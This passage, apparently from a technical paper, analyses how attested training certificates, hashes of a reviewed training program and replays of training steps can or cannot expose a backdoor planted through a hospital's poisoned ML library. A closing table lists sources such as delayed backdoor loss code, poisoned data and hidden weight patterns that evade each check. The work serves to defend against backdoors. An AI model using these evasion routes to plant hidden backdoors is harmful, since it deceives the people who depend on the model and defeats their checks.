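The certificate is correct in that the training did follow the sealed program. Because the verifier doesn't need to see this program, companies can keep their methods private, but nobody outside the hospital is likely to notice the second loss.

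Comparing the sealed program with a reviewed one would close this gap. An expert would export the training step from a clean copy of the library, read the result, and publish its hash. The program exported from the hospital's poisoned library would have a different hash, so the hospital could stop before the first training step. This is close to the signed graph that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed in 2021, but it covers the whole training step, and the replays check what the machine did against the program.

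This would require a small change to the current design. In Liu and Sharma's description, each hash includes a secret that changes with every run, so the same program gets a new hash each time. The attestor would have to record an ordinary hash as well. The expert and the hospital would need to export with the same software versions and settings.

The replays are still needed even with a reviewed hash. Tampered code could count steps in Python and add the backdoor loss only later. The exported program would then be clean, and its hash would match the expert's. But once the attack began, the real updates would differ from the sealed program's, and checking any altered step would expose it.

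| Source of the backdoor | Do the replays expose it? | Does comparing the hash with a reviewed one expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss code that is active when the system seals the step | No | Yes, before training starts |
| Loss code that becomes active later, outside the sealed program | Yes, if the prover checks an altered step | No |
| Code inside the marked function that alters inputs or labels from the start | No | Yes, before training starts |
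| Poisoned examples in the declared dataset | No | No |
| A hidden pattern in the random starting weights | No | No |
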